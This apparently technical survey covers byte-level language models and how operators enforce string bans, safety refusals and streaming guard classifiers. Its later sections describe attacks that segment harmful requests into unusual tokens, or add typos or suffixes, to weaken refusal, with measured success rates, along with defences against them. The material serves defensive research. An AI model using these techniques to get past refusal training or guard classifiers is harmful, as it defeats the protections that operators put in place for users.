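Developers can avoid the conversion by training the model to output bytes directly. Every text then has only one sequence of bytes, so there are no alternative segmentations. But the retrained model's probabilities differ from those of the original token-based model.

Several teams start from a trained token model because training a byte model from scratch is expensive. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) trains a new model first to reproduce the token model's outputs from raw bytes, then to predict the next byte. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) deals with the probabilities that such a byte model should imitate. The token model's next-token probabilities are enough to calculate exact probabilities for the first byte of a token. They are also enough for later bytes if all the tokens that match the bytes so far have the same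 length. If one of them is shorter, the next byte may depend on what the model would write after that token, which takes another prediction.

Most of these models still group bytes internally into patches, so the largest part of the network runs once per patch rather than once per byte. *Bolmo* (2025), a byte-level version of the open model Olmo 3 7B, uses patches this way. When generating text, it has to predict where each patch ends without knowing the next byte. Hayase and colleagues warn that patches may bring back something like the prompt boundary problem, depending on the design.

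In *One Byte, One Token* (November 2026), Zhang, Tong and colleagues described a conversion without patches. They took Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and deleted every merged token from its vocabulary. This left 384 of the 248,320 entries: the 256 single bytes, some special tokens and unused places. They kept the rest of the network's structure and trained the model further for 179 hours on eight graphics processors, using encyclopedia text and answers the original model had written.

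The model kept most of its abilities. When it answered without writing out its reasoning first, it solved 96.0% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 96.4% for the original. It lost four to six points on a Chinese exam and on following instructions. It became better at tasks that involve spelling but worse at identifying Chinese characters that sound alike, where its score fell from 96.5% to 57.5%. In a small test of 22 languages, its writing broke down in 11, probably because the new training text was only in Chinese and English.

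It also slowed from 115 to 24 characters per second on English text because, as with ByteSampler, each step took about as long as before but produced only one byte. On other hardware, a smaller network that drafts several bytes ahead recovered some of the lost speed.

Writing single bytes also caused errors that a token model rarely makes. A Chinese character takes three bytes, and with random sampling the model sometimes drew a wrong one in the middle, producing either a different character or invalid UTF-8. Zhang and colleagues added a mask that allows only bytes that can continue the current character. At first the mask made things worse. The serving software prepared each step before the previous one had finished, so the mask was always one byte behind and blocked the correct bytes, and the output was almost entirely replacement symbols. A byte-level ban could fail in the same way, because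 it also depends on knowing the last byte.

Repetition was harder to fix. Zhang and colleagues tested pilot models on 198 difficult science questions, always taking the most likely byte. In 34 cases, the output ran to the limit of 16,384 bytes without giving an answer, which never happened with the original token model. About half of these outputs repeated the same few bytes, and the rest went over the question again and again. The usual remedy, penalizing tokens that have already occurred, didn't help with the final model because nearly every common byte has occurred within a few steps. In the pilot models, random sampling reduced the number of unanswered questions from 34 to 24.

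## Enforcing a ban byte by byte, and what it does to the output

A byte-level sampler can enforce a ban with the same matching automaton that the software uses to build token masks. Before each draw, the sampler looks up the automaton's state and sets to zero the probability of any byte that would complete a banned string. It then rescales the other probabilities to sum to one, draws a byte, and advances the automaton. For a ban on "bad", the sampler blocks "d" when the text ends in "ba" and blocks nothing otherwise.

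The output starts empty, and the sampler can never add a byte that completes a banned string, so the output is guaranteed never to contain one. This holds however the text is tokenized, because a text has only one sequence of bytes.

During token sampling, a complete text-level mask gives the same guarantee as a byte-level mask. Both stop every text that contains a banned string, and neither rules out any other text, as long as the vocabulary includes all 256 single bytes. The byte mask is easier to build. It needs one bit per byte value, or 32 bytes per state, so a list with 10,000 states takes about 320 kilobytes instead of the 63 megabytes for GPT-2's tokens. It also leaves less room for programming mistakes, because a byte can't straddle the edge of a banned string. But drawing every byte separately makes generation several times slower, and a byte mask usually disturbs the rest of the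 output more than a token mask does.

### What happens to "bat"

A byte mask takes effect only at the last byte of a banned string, after the sampler has written the rest. In the worked example with "bad", the text has a 0.0272 probability of beginning with "ba". That total includes 0.0208 for "bad", 0.0020 for the token "bat", and 0.0044 for other continuations of "ba".

The mask doesn't affect the first two bytes, so the sampler still writes "ba" with a probability of 0.0272. It then has to pick something other than "d", and every remaining continuation becomes more likely by the same factor:

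0.0272 / 0.0064 = 4.25

The probability of "bat" therefore rises from 0.002 to 0.0085.

Suppose the operator had instead generated many texts without a ban and discarded those with "bad" at this point. The remaining texts would have a total probability of 0.9792, and "bat" would make up 0.002 / 0.9792 ≈ 0.00204 of them. They would follow the true conditional distribution, which is the model's own distribution given that the banned string doesn't occur. This distribution preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two permitted texts.

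| Text | No ban | Byte mask | Token mask | True conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 0.0208 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "bat" | 0.0020 | 0.0085 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Other text that begins with "ba" | 0.0044 | 0.0187 | 0.0051 | 0.0045 |
| Everything else | 0.9728 | 0.9728 | 0.9928 | 0.9935 |

The token mask comes close to the true conditional because the model usually writes "bad" as a single token, so the mask blocks the word before any of it is in the output. This advantage shrinks when the model spells a word with several tokens. After "Hyp" + "nop" + "atu", a token sampler is almost as committed to "Hypnopaturist" as a byte sampler.

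*AdapTrack* (2025), a paper on constrained decoding, derives the general rule for how step-by-step masks change the ratio between two permitted texts. Let Z be the share of the probability that survives the mask at a given step. Then for any permitted text of n steps,

P(text with masks) = P(text) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

For "bat", the first two values of Z are 1 and the third is 0.0064 / 0.0272 ≈ 0.235. A text has Z = 1 throughout and keeps its old probability if the ban never rules out a possible next byte along the way. True conditioning divides the probability of every permitted text by the same number, here 0.9792, so the ratios between those probabilities stay the same. Vieira and colleagues call the unwanted change in these ratios under byte-by-byte enforcement "warping".

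The effect is much larger than in the example when the model gives the last byte a probability close to 1. If that probability is 99.9%, Z is 0.001, and every other continuation becomes a thousand times more likely. These continuations had almost no probability before the mask, so many of them will be misspellings or nonsense. The mask also doesn't make the beginning of the string any rarer, so most of a banned password can still appear.

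A mask can also let the model make a bad choice of words long before the rule causes a problem. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A model could write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, and then have no sensible way to continue. A very low Z indicates that this has happened.

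Some filters respond by relaxing the ban. The Antislop sampler has a soft setting, which makes a banned phrase less likely without ruling it out. In an example from Paech and colleagues, "tapestry" is banned and the model writes "The art of Tapestry". The software goes back and lowers the word's probability, but the next candidate, "Mural", is still only about a twentieth as likely as "Tapestry". The sampler ignores candidates less than a tenth as likely as the best one, so it picks "Tapestry" again, and the software then stops checking that position to avoid a loop. The soft setting suits an editor who wants less purple prose, but an operator who needs the ban to hold must use the hard setting.

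An operator who needs byte sampling for other reasons can avoid most of the extra distortion. ByteSampler can already apply a temperature to token probabilities before adding them up into byte probabilities, and it could apply a token mask at the same point. The software would run the automaton along each branch of the tree, mask the tokens that complete a banned string, and then compute the probability of each byte. The probability of "Bat" would be about 0.00204. But ordinary token sampling with the same mask is several times faster and would give the same output distribution, apart from the non-canonical sequences that ByteSampler drops.

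Byte-level control has a clearer advantage when the aim is to discourage a text rather than forbid it. *Anchored Decoding* limits how far a model's output probabilities can depart from those of a safer reference model, to stop the model from reproducing copyrighted passages. Its byte-level version applies the limit at every byte, so it can steer the output away from a memorized passage at the exact character where the two models diverge, even mid-token.

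### Throwing away whole texts

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to get the true conditional distribution. The software generates a complete text without a mask, searches it for banned strings, and starts again if it finds one. The texts that pass follow that distribution exactly, and the method needs only ordinary token sampling. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses rejection sampling as the ground truth for judging faster methods.

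The average number of drafts is one divided by the probability that a draft is clean. With one occasion like that in the worked example, the average is 1.02 drafts. With 50 independent occasions it is about 2.9, and with 200 about 67. The software can abandon a draft as soon as a banned string appears, which saves some of the work.

Rejection is often too slow for enforcing a format, because a model may almost never produce a valid text by chance. It suits bans better, since most texts don't contain a given rare word, but it still fails when the prompt makes the word very likely. The software also can't show the reader anything until it has checked the whole text, because a match in the last sentence means discarding everything. Backtracking to the start of the word avoids this delay but leaves the earlier text in place, including whatever made the word likely.

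### Looking ahead

The software could also avoid the wrong turn in the first place, by weighting each byte according to the chance that the text stays clear of the ban afterwards:

P(b | s, no banned string) = P(b | s) × h(s + b) / h(s)

Here s is the text so far, b is the next byte, and h(s) is the probability that a text beginning with s ends without a banned string. In the example, h is 0.9792 before the word and 0.235 after "ba". The probability of writing "ba" therefore drops from 0.0272 to

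0.0272 × 0.235 / 0.9792 ≈ 0.0065

From there, "bat" has a probability of 0.0020 / 0.0064, or about 31%, which gives the correct 0.00204. The formula needs no separate mask, because h is zero for any text that already contains a banned string.

Calculating h requires summing over every possible continuation of the text. Ahmed and colleagues point out that this is intractable even for a rule as simple as requiring a sentence to end with the word "dog".

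Dang and colleagues estimate it with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model for which software can compute such sums exactly. They train it on text from the language model and combine it with an automaton for the rule. With Llama 3.1 8B writing function calls (requests to other software), they measured these speeds:

| Method | Time compared with unrestricted sampling |
|---|---|
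| Ordinary mask | 1.08 times |
| Mask with yes-or-no look-ahead | 1.10 times |
| Small hidden Markov model | 3.1 times |
| Large hidden Markov model | 10.2 times |

Training the simpler model takes another two to five hours on a graphics processor, once per language model.

The yes-or-no version removes a token only if no permitted text could follow it within the length limit. This is useful for formats, where a model might open brackets until it runs out of room to close them. It would do little for a ban on plain strings, because almost any beginning has some clean continuation. After "ba", a clean continuation is possible but unlikely, and the yes-or-no version doesn't account for how unlikely it is.

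### Running several texts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the distortion after the fact. The software writes several texts in parallel, known as particles, and treats those that the mask has favoured too much as less important:

1. Each particle draws its next token or byte with the ban's mask on.
2. The software multiplies the particle's weight by Z, the share of probability that survived the mask.
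3. When the weights become uneven, it draws a new set of particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights. Particles with low weights tend to disappear, and copies of others take their place.
4. At the end, it picks one particle, again in proportion to the weights.

In the example, a particle that has written "ba" and is about to draw the next byte gets a weight of 0.235, while a particle that started a different word keeps a weight of 1. With ten particles, this weighting lowers the probability of "bat" from 0.0085 to about 0.0022. Adding more particles brings the probability closer to the exact value, 0.00204, which it reaches only in the limit of infinitely many particles.

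For banned strings, the automaton supplies the whole mask, so the software gets Z without extra computation. Other rules may rely on a program that can test only one token at a time. For these rules, Lipkin and colleagues' method draws a token, tests it, and removes it from the choices if it fails. It then runs one extra round, which makes its estimate of Z right on average, and calculates that estimate from the number of failures and the total probability of the removed tokens.

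In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) run the method over bytes to combine models with different tokenizers. They also show that step-by-step probabilities can mislead. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and looked for completions that were likely after both. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities at each step gave too much weight to bland endings such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions instead gave scores that had a correlation of 0.96 with those from a prompt that asked for a "physicist and author", compared with 0.09 for the step-by-step scores.

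Chan and colleagues mostly used ten particles, which means running the model for ten texts to get one. Their byte probabilities are approximate because they come from beam summing. In a live chat, the software can safely display only the part of the text that all the particles share, because step 3 can replace the beginning of a text.

A better way of drawing the particles reduces the number needed. In Dang and colleagues' function-calling test, an ordinary mask got 69.7% right with 16 particles, while the large hidden Markov model got 70.5% with four and 71.6% with 16. On a database task, a small hidden Markov model did worse than the ordinary mask with one particle (56.2% against 59.8%) but better with eight (69.1% against 67.2%). These tasks all required output in a certain form. A ban on a few strings interferes much less often, so the gain would probably be smaller.

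### Repairing a finished draft

Ahmed and colleagues start from a complete draft and resample it, a method they call Gen-C:

1. The model writes a draft without any restriction.
2. For each position in the draft, the software calculates how likely every possible token would be there if all the other tokens stayed the same.
3. It treats the positions as independent, which makes it possible to apply the ban exactly, and draws new versions of the text that satisfy it.
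4. It weights each version by how far its probability in step 3 differs from the probability the language model gives it, and picks one according to the weights.

In their example, a draft that begins "He's full of" and ends in a swear word becomes "He's full time employed". A mask would have kept "full of" and replaced only the last word.

They tested the method on a public list of offensive words, to which they added each word with a leading space. The tokenizer split these into 871 different tokens. Many are harmless by themselves and matter only next to certain others, so Ahmed and colleagues call them "possibly-bad". All other tokens count as a single "good" symbol, so the software has to distinguish 872 symbols instead of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens. Each continuation had at most 20 tokens. An automatic classifier then rated the output, and the table shows the percentage of prompts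 that led to at least one toxic continuation:

| Prompts | No ban | Word mask | Gen-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.3 | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| Toxic | 38.3 | 32.4 | 28.0 |
| Non-toxic | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.4 |

Both filters used the same word list, and a larger language model scored their output as equally fluent. Ahmed and colleagues' explanation is that the mask leaves the model with a sentence whose intent is already toxic. The test supports this, but it covers only short continuations and doesn't report how often a listed word got through either filter.

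Gen-C still misses longer tokens that contain a banned word because it checks canonical tokens. Searching the candidate's decoded text would catch those.

Even true conditioning doesn't always improve the output. Vieira and colleagues compared it with a step-by-step mask for a different rule, which allows only canonical tokens. True conditioning predicted real text better for all six models on a set of news articles, but the mask did better for five of the six on Wikipedia articles. This can happen because true conditioning follows the model's distribution, which only approximates how people write. For a short list of rare words, a text-level token mask is usually close enough. The methods that need more computation make sense when the model would often produce the banned text.

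### Broken characters

Most characters outside English take more than one byte, so one might worry that a banned byte string could match the end of one character and the beginning of the next. In valid UTF-8 this can't happen, because the encoding uses separate ranges of bytes for different purposes. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, reproduce the official table, which comes down to this:

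| Byte (hexadecimal) | Use |
|---|---|
| 00 to 7F | a whole character, such as "a" |
| 80 to BF | second, third or fourth byte of a character |
| C2 to DF | first byte of two |
| E0 to EF | first byte of three |
| F0 to F4 | first byte of four |

UTF-8 never uses 13 of the 256 byte values, and a byte that starts one character never occurs in the middle of another. A banned string that is valid text begins with such a starting byte, so a match has to start at a character boundary. The first byte of a character also determines its length, so the match has to end at a boundary too. For example, "©" is C2 A9 and "é" is C3 A9. They share their second byte, but a ban on "©" never matches "é".

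Unicode allows "é" to be written as one character or as a plain "e" followed by a separate accent character. A ban on "cafe" will match "café" if the text uses the second form.

Invalid UTF-8 is harder to avoid. Firestone and colleagues prove that a model can produce it if any token in the vocabulary is not valid UTF-8 by itself. Every vocabulary with all 256 single bytes contains such tokens, so the problem affects both token and byte samplers.

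Banning a character makes invalid UTF-8 more likely. Suppose the operator bans "é" and the model has written C3, with nearly all the probability for the next byte on A9. The mask removes A9 and scales up the probabilities of the remaining bytes. The sampler may then pick A8, which makes "è", or it may pick a space or an ordinary letter, which leaves half a character behind. Some ban lists make invalid output unavoidable once a character has been started. The bytes F0 9F 98 begin exactly 64 characters, including most of the common smiley faces. If an operator bans all 64, the sampler can still write those three bytes, and then every possible next byte is either banned or invalid.

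Broken characters can also defeat the ban. Suppose the model writes "b", then a stray C3, then "ad". The automaton finds no match, but if the interface silently drops the invalid byte, the reader sees "bad". The Unicode standard, which Firestone and colleagues quote, strongly discourages dropping invalid bytes because joining the text on either side can give it a new meaning.

The remedy is to combine the ban with a second mask that permits only bytes that can continue valid text. The software should also ban the beginning of a character if every valid way to finish it is banned. With the 64 smileys, it would then mask byte 98 after F0 9F. This is the same yes-or-no look-ahead as before, and it is worth using here.

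Filters that check characters instead of bytes can fail when a character is split between tokens. Firestone and colleagues describe such a case in SynCode, a library for constrained decoding. SynCode used to check characters, and it crashed on all 100 examples in a test that asked for a single emoji. After its developers switched to bytes, it didn't crash on any of them, and the model chose the right emoji in 62.

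### Testing a ban with harmless strings

An operator can test a filter without using the real list of banned strings, which may contain slurs or passwords. The test strings should resemble the real ones in form. A useful set would include a common single-token word, a rare name that takes several tokens, a phrase with a space, and a word with an accent or a non-Latin character.

The tester should first check the table that maps each token to its bytes. *GRID* (2026), a paper on generating database queries, notes that two token IDs can have the same spelling, while a mask works on IDs. Some vocabularies also store single bytes as labels, such as `<0x62>` for "b", and a filter that reads the label as ordinary characters will not recognize the "b". The tester should therefore group the IDs by their actual bytes and check that the mask treats every ID in a group alike.

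The next step, which needs no language model, is to list every segmentation of each test string and feed each one to the filter token by token. The filter should allow every token until the one that would complete the string, which it should block. A six-letter word such as "kettle" has at most 32 segmentations, unless some tokens share a spelling. The tester should also include tokens that begin before the string or extend past it, such as " kettle" and "kettles". For a long phrase, it is easier to test each token at each position. A 20-byte phrase has at most 210 combinations of a starting position and a token within it, far fewer than its possible segmentations. A byte sampler has only one sequence to test per string, but the tester should still confirm that the software never switches back to unmasked token sampling partway through a reply.

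Matches that cross the edge of the prompt need a separate test. The tester splits "kettle" at each of its five internal boundaries, puts the first part at the end of the prompt, and tries to generate the rest. The filter should block the word from being completed every time if the ban covers the whole document, and allow it if the ban covers only the reply. With ByteSampler, the token the software chooses at the boundary may repeat the last few bytes of the prompt, so the tester should check that the automaton doesn't process those bytes twice.

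To count over-blocking, the tester runs the filter over a large sample of harmless text and records each place where it would block the token or byte that actually comes next. For example, a ban on "art" would also block "party". With the model attached, the software can also log Z at each step. Where Z is very low, the filter is forcing the model into unlikely text, and those passages are worth having a person read. To measure the distortion, the tester can generate one set of texts with the mask and another by rejection, then compare how often neighbours such as "bat" occur in each.

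The last test uses the complete system with the same sampling settings and serving software as the real service. The prompts should make the test string likely to appear. Paech and colleagues, for instance, asked for a 500-word story that used the banned phrase exactly three times. The tester then searches for the string in the text the reader would see, after any clean-up by the interface.

If N independent samples contain no leak, the true leak rate could still be above zero. A rate of p would produce N clean samples with a probability of (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/N at 95% confidence:

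| Clean samples | Leak rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,700 | 0.08% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test, and someone trying to get around the filter will pick different ones. If one of the N samples leaks, the limit rises to about 4.7/N. The operator of a token-level ban can use that as an estimate. A complete text-level or byte mask should never leak, so a single match means the software has a bug, which the tester should find before drawing more samples.

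## Prompts and trained safety classifiers

A ban on strings can stop a slur or a password, but much of what operators want to stop, such as instructions for making a weapon, has no fixed wording. For this content, they rely on the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and often on a trained classifier that reads the reply. The model and the classifier both work on tokens, so how text is split into tokens can affect both, but byte-level sampling does little for either.

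### Refusal and unfamiliar tokens

A model that normally refuses a harmful request may comply when the same bytes are split into unusual tokens. The model still understands the request, but its safety training covered only canonical tokenizations.

Zheng and colleagues measured the understanding. They compared scores on 20 benchmarks when the prompt was in canonical tokens, in a random finer segmentation, and in single characters. The table shows the average percentage of its normal performance that each model kept:

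| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

These models had all been instruction-tuned. Before tuning, models given single characters wrote misspelled nonsense such as "Yoou" and "haviin", though they recognized the words they were given. When asked to repeat a word given in unusual tokens, the untuned Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the tuned version 92.0%. But neither could reliably tell such a word from a real misspelling, scoring 48.2% and 55.8% where guessing would score 50%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both models mistake unusual tokens for bad spelling. The untuned model imitates the errors, while the tuned one has learned to answer fluently whatever the question looks like.

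Refusal doesn't carry over as well to other segmentations. Wolf and colleagues looked for it inside OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. They trained the probe to separate harmful from harmless requests in canonical tokens, and it recognized all 63 held-out harmful requests. When the same requests were segmented in ways selected to weaken refusal, it recognized only 31.7%.

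A second probe, for the topic of the request, fell from 76.2% to 58.7%. Random segmentations of the same length lowered it just as much, but they lowered the refusal signal only to 60.3%. The selected segmentations therefore did extra damage only to the refusal signal.

The rest of the refusal mechanism still worked. When Wolf and colleagues took requests that the model had answered unsafely and added the missing signal to its internal state, the model refused 78.7% of them. The same addition also made it refuse 55% of harmless requests, so it is not a defence in itself.

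### What a byte interface changes

If callers can send only text, the service has to encode it, and the tokenizer returns the canonical token sequence, so non-canonical prompts can't reach the model. This is true whether the service samples tokens or bytes, so byte-level sampling adds no protection here.

If callers can send token IDs, the service can decode them and encode the resulting text again:

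prompt for the model = encode(decode(T))

A service can decode a prompt's tokens to text and encode the text again before passing it to the model, which turns "th" + "e" into "the". The round-trip test uses the same two operations, and neither requires running the model. The service could instead reject prompts that fail the test, but it would also reject legitimate ones, because a program that encodes two pieces of text separately and joins the tokens will often produce a non-canonical pair at the join.

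For the same reason, the service should re-encode each message as a whole. It should also insert the special tokens between messages itself, and treat any text that looks like a special token as ordinary text. Each model reply becomes part of the next prompt, so if the service keeps the reply's token IDs to save time, any non-canonical tokens stay in the conversation. Re-encoding the reply removes them, but the service then has to recompute its stored data from the first changed token onwards.

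Exact byte-level sampling does help at the end of a prompt, where re-encoding doesn't fix the prompt boundary problem. But in a chat, a special token normally closes the user's message, so the problem doesn't arise.

Re-encoding is a small drawback for callers who have a good reason to choose their own tokens. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100" + "000" + "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. A service could offer this grouping as an option and still refuse arbitrary token IDs.

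Re-encoding does not undo changes to the text itself, so protection against them has to be in the model. A misspelled word has its own canonical tokens, which may be just as unfamiliar to the model as an odd segmentation of the correct word. When Wolf and colleagues put random typing errors into harmful requests and encoded them canonically, OLMo's rate of unsafe replies rose from zero to 19.5%. Protection also has to be in the model when people download it and run it with their own software, since they can skip re-encoding.

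### Consistency training

Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned models to respond in the same way to every segmentation of a prompt:

1. They made two copies of the model, a reference that stayed fixed and a student that learned.
2. The reference received a prompt in canonical tokens.
3. The student received the same prompt in canonical tokens and in eight random segmentations, which had 3.6 times as many tokens on average.
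4. The training reduced the difference between the student's behaviour and the reference's. To save computation, it used only the canonical prompt and the two random segmentations with the largest differences.

The method needs no safety labels or written answers, because the reference shows how the student should behave. One version trained the student to match the reference's next-token probabilities along a reply of up to 128 tokens. Two others trained it to match the reference's internal state, one only at the end of the prompt and the other along the reply as well.

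Wolf and colleagues proved that randomly segmenting the prompt doesn't change the lowest achievable training loss. A random split depends only on the prompt, so it adds no information about the right answer. In theory, a model can therefore become consistent without getting worse at anything else, but every model they trained lost some accuracy.

The main test on OLMo used 200 harmful requests that were not in the training data and searched for new segmentations against each trained model. With the version that matches probabilities, the share of requests that drew an unsafe reply fell from 40.0% to 2.0%. The model refused harmless requests that sound harmful about as often as before (6.8% against 6.5%).

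The next table covers three model families. The OLMo rows come from a separate set of runs, so the first differs slightly from the figure above. The last three columns show the change in benchmark scores, in percentage points:

| Model and what the student matched | Unsafe replies (%) | Knowledge | School maths | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, probabilities | 32.0 → 0.5 | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
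| Llama 3.2 3B, state at end of prompt | 32.0 → 1.5 | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, state along reply too | 32.0 → 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.4 | −13.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B, probabilities | 40.0 → 2.8 | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B, state at end of prompt | 40.0 → 3.2 | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B, state along reply too | 40.0 → 4.0 | −1.2 | −4.5 | −10.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, probabilities | 38.5 → 9.5 | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
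| Gemma 3 4B, state at end of prompt | 38.5 → 4.0 | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, state along reply too | 38.5 → 9.5 | −1.1 | −7.7 | −13.7 |

Some of these losses are severe. The Gemma model that was safest after training solved about 20% of the maths problems, down from 74.5% before. A service that controls its own encoding can keep non-canonical prompts out completely without losing accuracy, so it has little reason to accept such a loss for that purpose alone.

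The training did help with typing errors, which re-encoding can't fix. On the misspelled requests, two OLMo models trained on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts gave unsafe replies at most 1% of the time. For attacks that append text to the request, matching probabilities lowered the success rate on Llama but raised it on OLMo, from 65.5% to 81.6%, and on Gemma, from 46.5% to 73.5%. Matching the state at the end of the prompt lowered the success rate on all three, but this version also reduced Llama's knowledge score and Gemma's maths score the most.

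The results depended heavily on the training prompts, about 28% of which were harmful in the main run. With harmless prompts alone, unsafe replies on OLMo fell from 0.400 to only 0.315, and on the misspelled requests they rose from 19.5% to 26.5%. With harmful prompts alone, the model refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions. Segmenting each prompt in more ways did not make up for using fewer prompts, at least in the version that matches probabilities. When Wolf and colleagues trained Llama on an eighth as many prompts with eight times as many segmentations of each, the attack succeeded in 20.6% of sampled replies, compared with 2.2% after the full training.

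The probe helps explain why training on harmless prompts worked poorly. That training removed about three quarters of the difference between random and canonical segmentations of harmful requests in OLMo's last layer, but the probe recognized only 33.3% of the attacked requests, compared with 31.7% before training. After training on the mixture, the same probe recognized 92.1%, or 98.4% in the version that matches the state at the end of the prompt. Training can make the model's internal states more similar overall without preserving the signal that triggers refusal. To preserve it, the training apparently has to include requests where that signal matters.

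### Stochastic tokenization

A simpler approach is stochastic tokenization, which means segmenting the training data at random and otherwise training as usual. Developers first used it to improve translation and spelling. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it as a defence in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*.

They began with StochasTok, a method that repeatedly picks a token and splits it into two smaller ones. It produces some segmentations more often than others and misses some entirely. For example, it can't turn "revolution" into "re" + "vol" + "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary, because the first split would have to produce one of them. Their own method, Uniform-K, picks with equal probability from all segmentations at a chosen distance from the canonical one.

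The main test used multiple-choice questions about spelling, such as which of four words ends in "o". A Llama model with a billion parameters, fine-tuned on canonical tokens, answered 94.0% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 64.2% when the questions were segmented randomly, and to 6.1% when an attacker chose the segmentation. After fine-tuning with Uniform-K, it answered 69.6% correctly under attack.

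Steger and colleagues also derived a bound on how much an attacker can change a model's output. Suppose the attacker may make up to k token edits to the segmentation. For each input, take the largest change in output that this allows, and average over inputs. The average is at most

γ = √2 × ‖W‖ × (d / (d − 1))² × C₁C₂ × √k

‖W‖ measures the size of the weights that turn tokens into vectors, d is the length of those vectors, and C₁C₂ reflects how strongly the attention layer can amplify a change in its input. Because of the square root, four times as many edits only double the bound.

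The formula applies to a model with a single layer, whereas real models have dozens. It also has no term for training, so stochastic tokenization can lower the bound only by shrinking the weights or weakening the amplification. Steger and colleagues offer some evidence for this, finding that different segmentations of the same common word produced more similar internal states after stochastic training. But an upper bound can be too loose to rule out a changed answer, and their experiments covered question answering, not refusal of harmful requests.

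They recommend stochastic tokenization for fine-tuning in general, but anyone who also relies on a token-level ban should randomize only the prompts and leave the answers canonical. When Wolf and colleagues used StochasTok on both prompts and answers, their heaviest setting lowered the attack's success rate on OLMo to 4.5%, but 42% of the model's output tokens were then non-canonical. With a lighter setting, the attack succeeded 20.5% of the time and about 6% of output tokens were still non-canonical.

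### Classifiers that read the reply as it appears

Many operators add a guard, a separate classifier that scores the conversation. A guard that scores only finished replies is of limited use when the user sees the text as it is generated, so newer guards classify the reply after every token.

Alibaba's Qwen team describes one such guard in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The team built it by attaching two small classifiers to the last layer of its Qwen3 language models, one for the user's prompt and one for the reply. After each token of the reply, the guard rates the text so far as safe, controversial or unsafe. To avoid false alarms from a single token, it flags a reply only after two bad ratings in a row.

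Training such a guard requires knowing where an unsafe reply becomes unsafe. The team estimated this automatically:

1. They cut the reply off after each token and had several models continue it.
2. A guard that reads complete replies judged the results. If at least 85% were unsafe or controversial, the cut-off text was a candidate.
3. A large language model then judged the cut-off text by itself, since some models drift into harmful text from a harmless beginning.
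4. The first token to satisfy both tests marked the boundary. Every token from there on received the label of the whole reply.

Reading only part of the text makes the guard somewhat less accurate. The team reports F1, which combines the share of flagged replies that were unsafe with the share of unsafe replies that were flagged. On English replies, the largest streaming version averaged 81.1 out of 100, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads complete replies. If both kinds of error were equally common, a score of 81.1 would mean that the guard missed about 19% of unsafe replies. A complete mask blocks every occurrence of a banned string, but it can't detect other unsafe text.

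In 86% of 813 unsafe or controversial replies, the guard raised its first flag in the sentence that human readers had marked as the first bad one. Detection was harder when the output included the model's written reasoning, and the guard caught the problem within 128 tokens in about two thirds of those cases.

An operator can combine such a guard with backtracking, much as with banned strings. The Qwen team held back the latest 40 tokens of a small model's output, rewound when the guard flagged the output, and allowed up to five retries. The share of safe replies to a set of harmful prompts rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens.

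### When the guard has another tokenizer

Qwen3Guard takes its input as Qwen3 tokens, and Qwen recommends it on the download page for models with the same tokenizer. For any other model, the operator has to re-encode the output in Qwen3's vocabulary and pass the tokens to the guard one by one. If the software passes the original IDs instead, the guard receives unrelated text. This may not raise an error, because many IDs are valid in both vocabularies. OpenAI's old example for banning "time" also used token IDs from the wrong vocabulary.

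Encoding a text that is still growing is awkward because new text can change earlier tokens. *TokTier* (2026), a paper on fast tokenization for model servers, gives the example of " pipeline", a single token in Llama 3.1's vocabulary. If the text arrives in two pieces that break inside the word, the tokenizer has to encode the first piece as other tokens, which are wrong once the second piece arrives. The guard may already have processed those tokens.

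The software can hold each token back from the guard until later text can no longer change it. This delays the guard slightly, but with BPE tokenizers a token becomes final after a limited number of further bytes. The software can also pass tokens on immediately and return the guard to an earlier saved state if they change. The worst choice is to encode each new piece of text separately and never correct the tokens, because the guard then reads non-canonical tokens, which its training probably didn't include.

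Byte-level sampling makes this mistake easier to make because every new piece is a single byte. A guard that receives each byte as its own token gets the whole reply split as finely as possible. The rule about two bad ratings in a row also changes meaning, because two tokens now cover two letters instead of a word or two.

When the guard and the model share a tokenizer, software may pass the model's tokens directly to the guard, including any non-canonical ones. ByteSampler helps a little here, because the tokens in its tree are canonical once they settle. The operator can get the same benefit with ordinary token sampling by decoding the output and re-encoding it for the guard.

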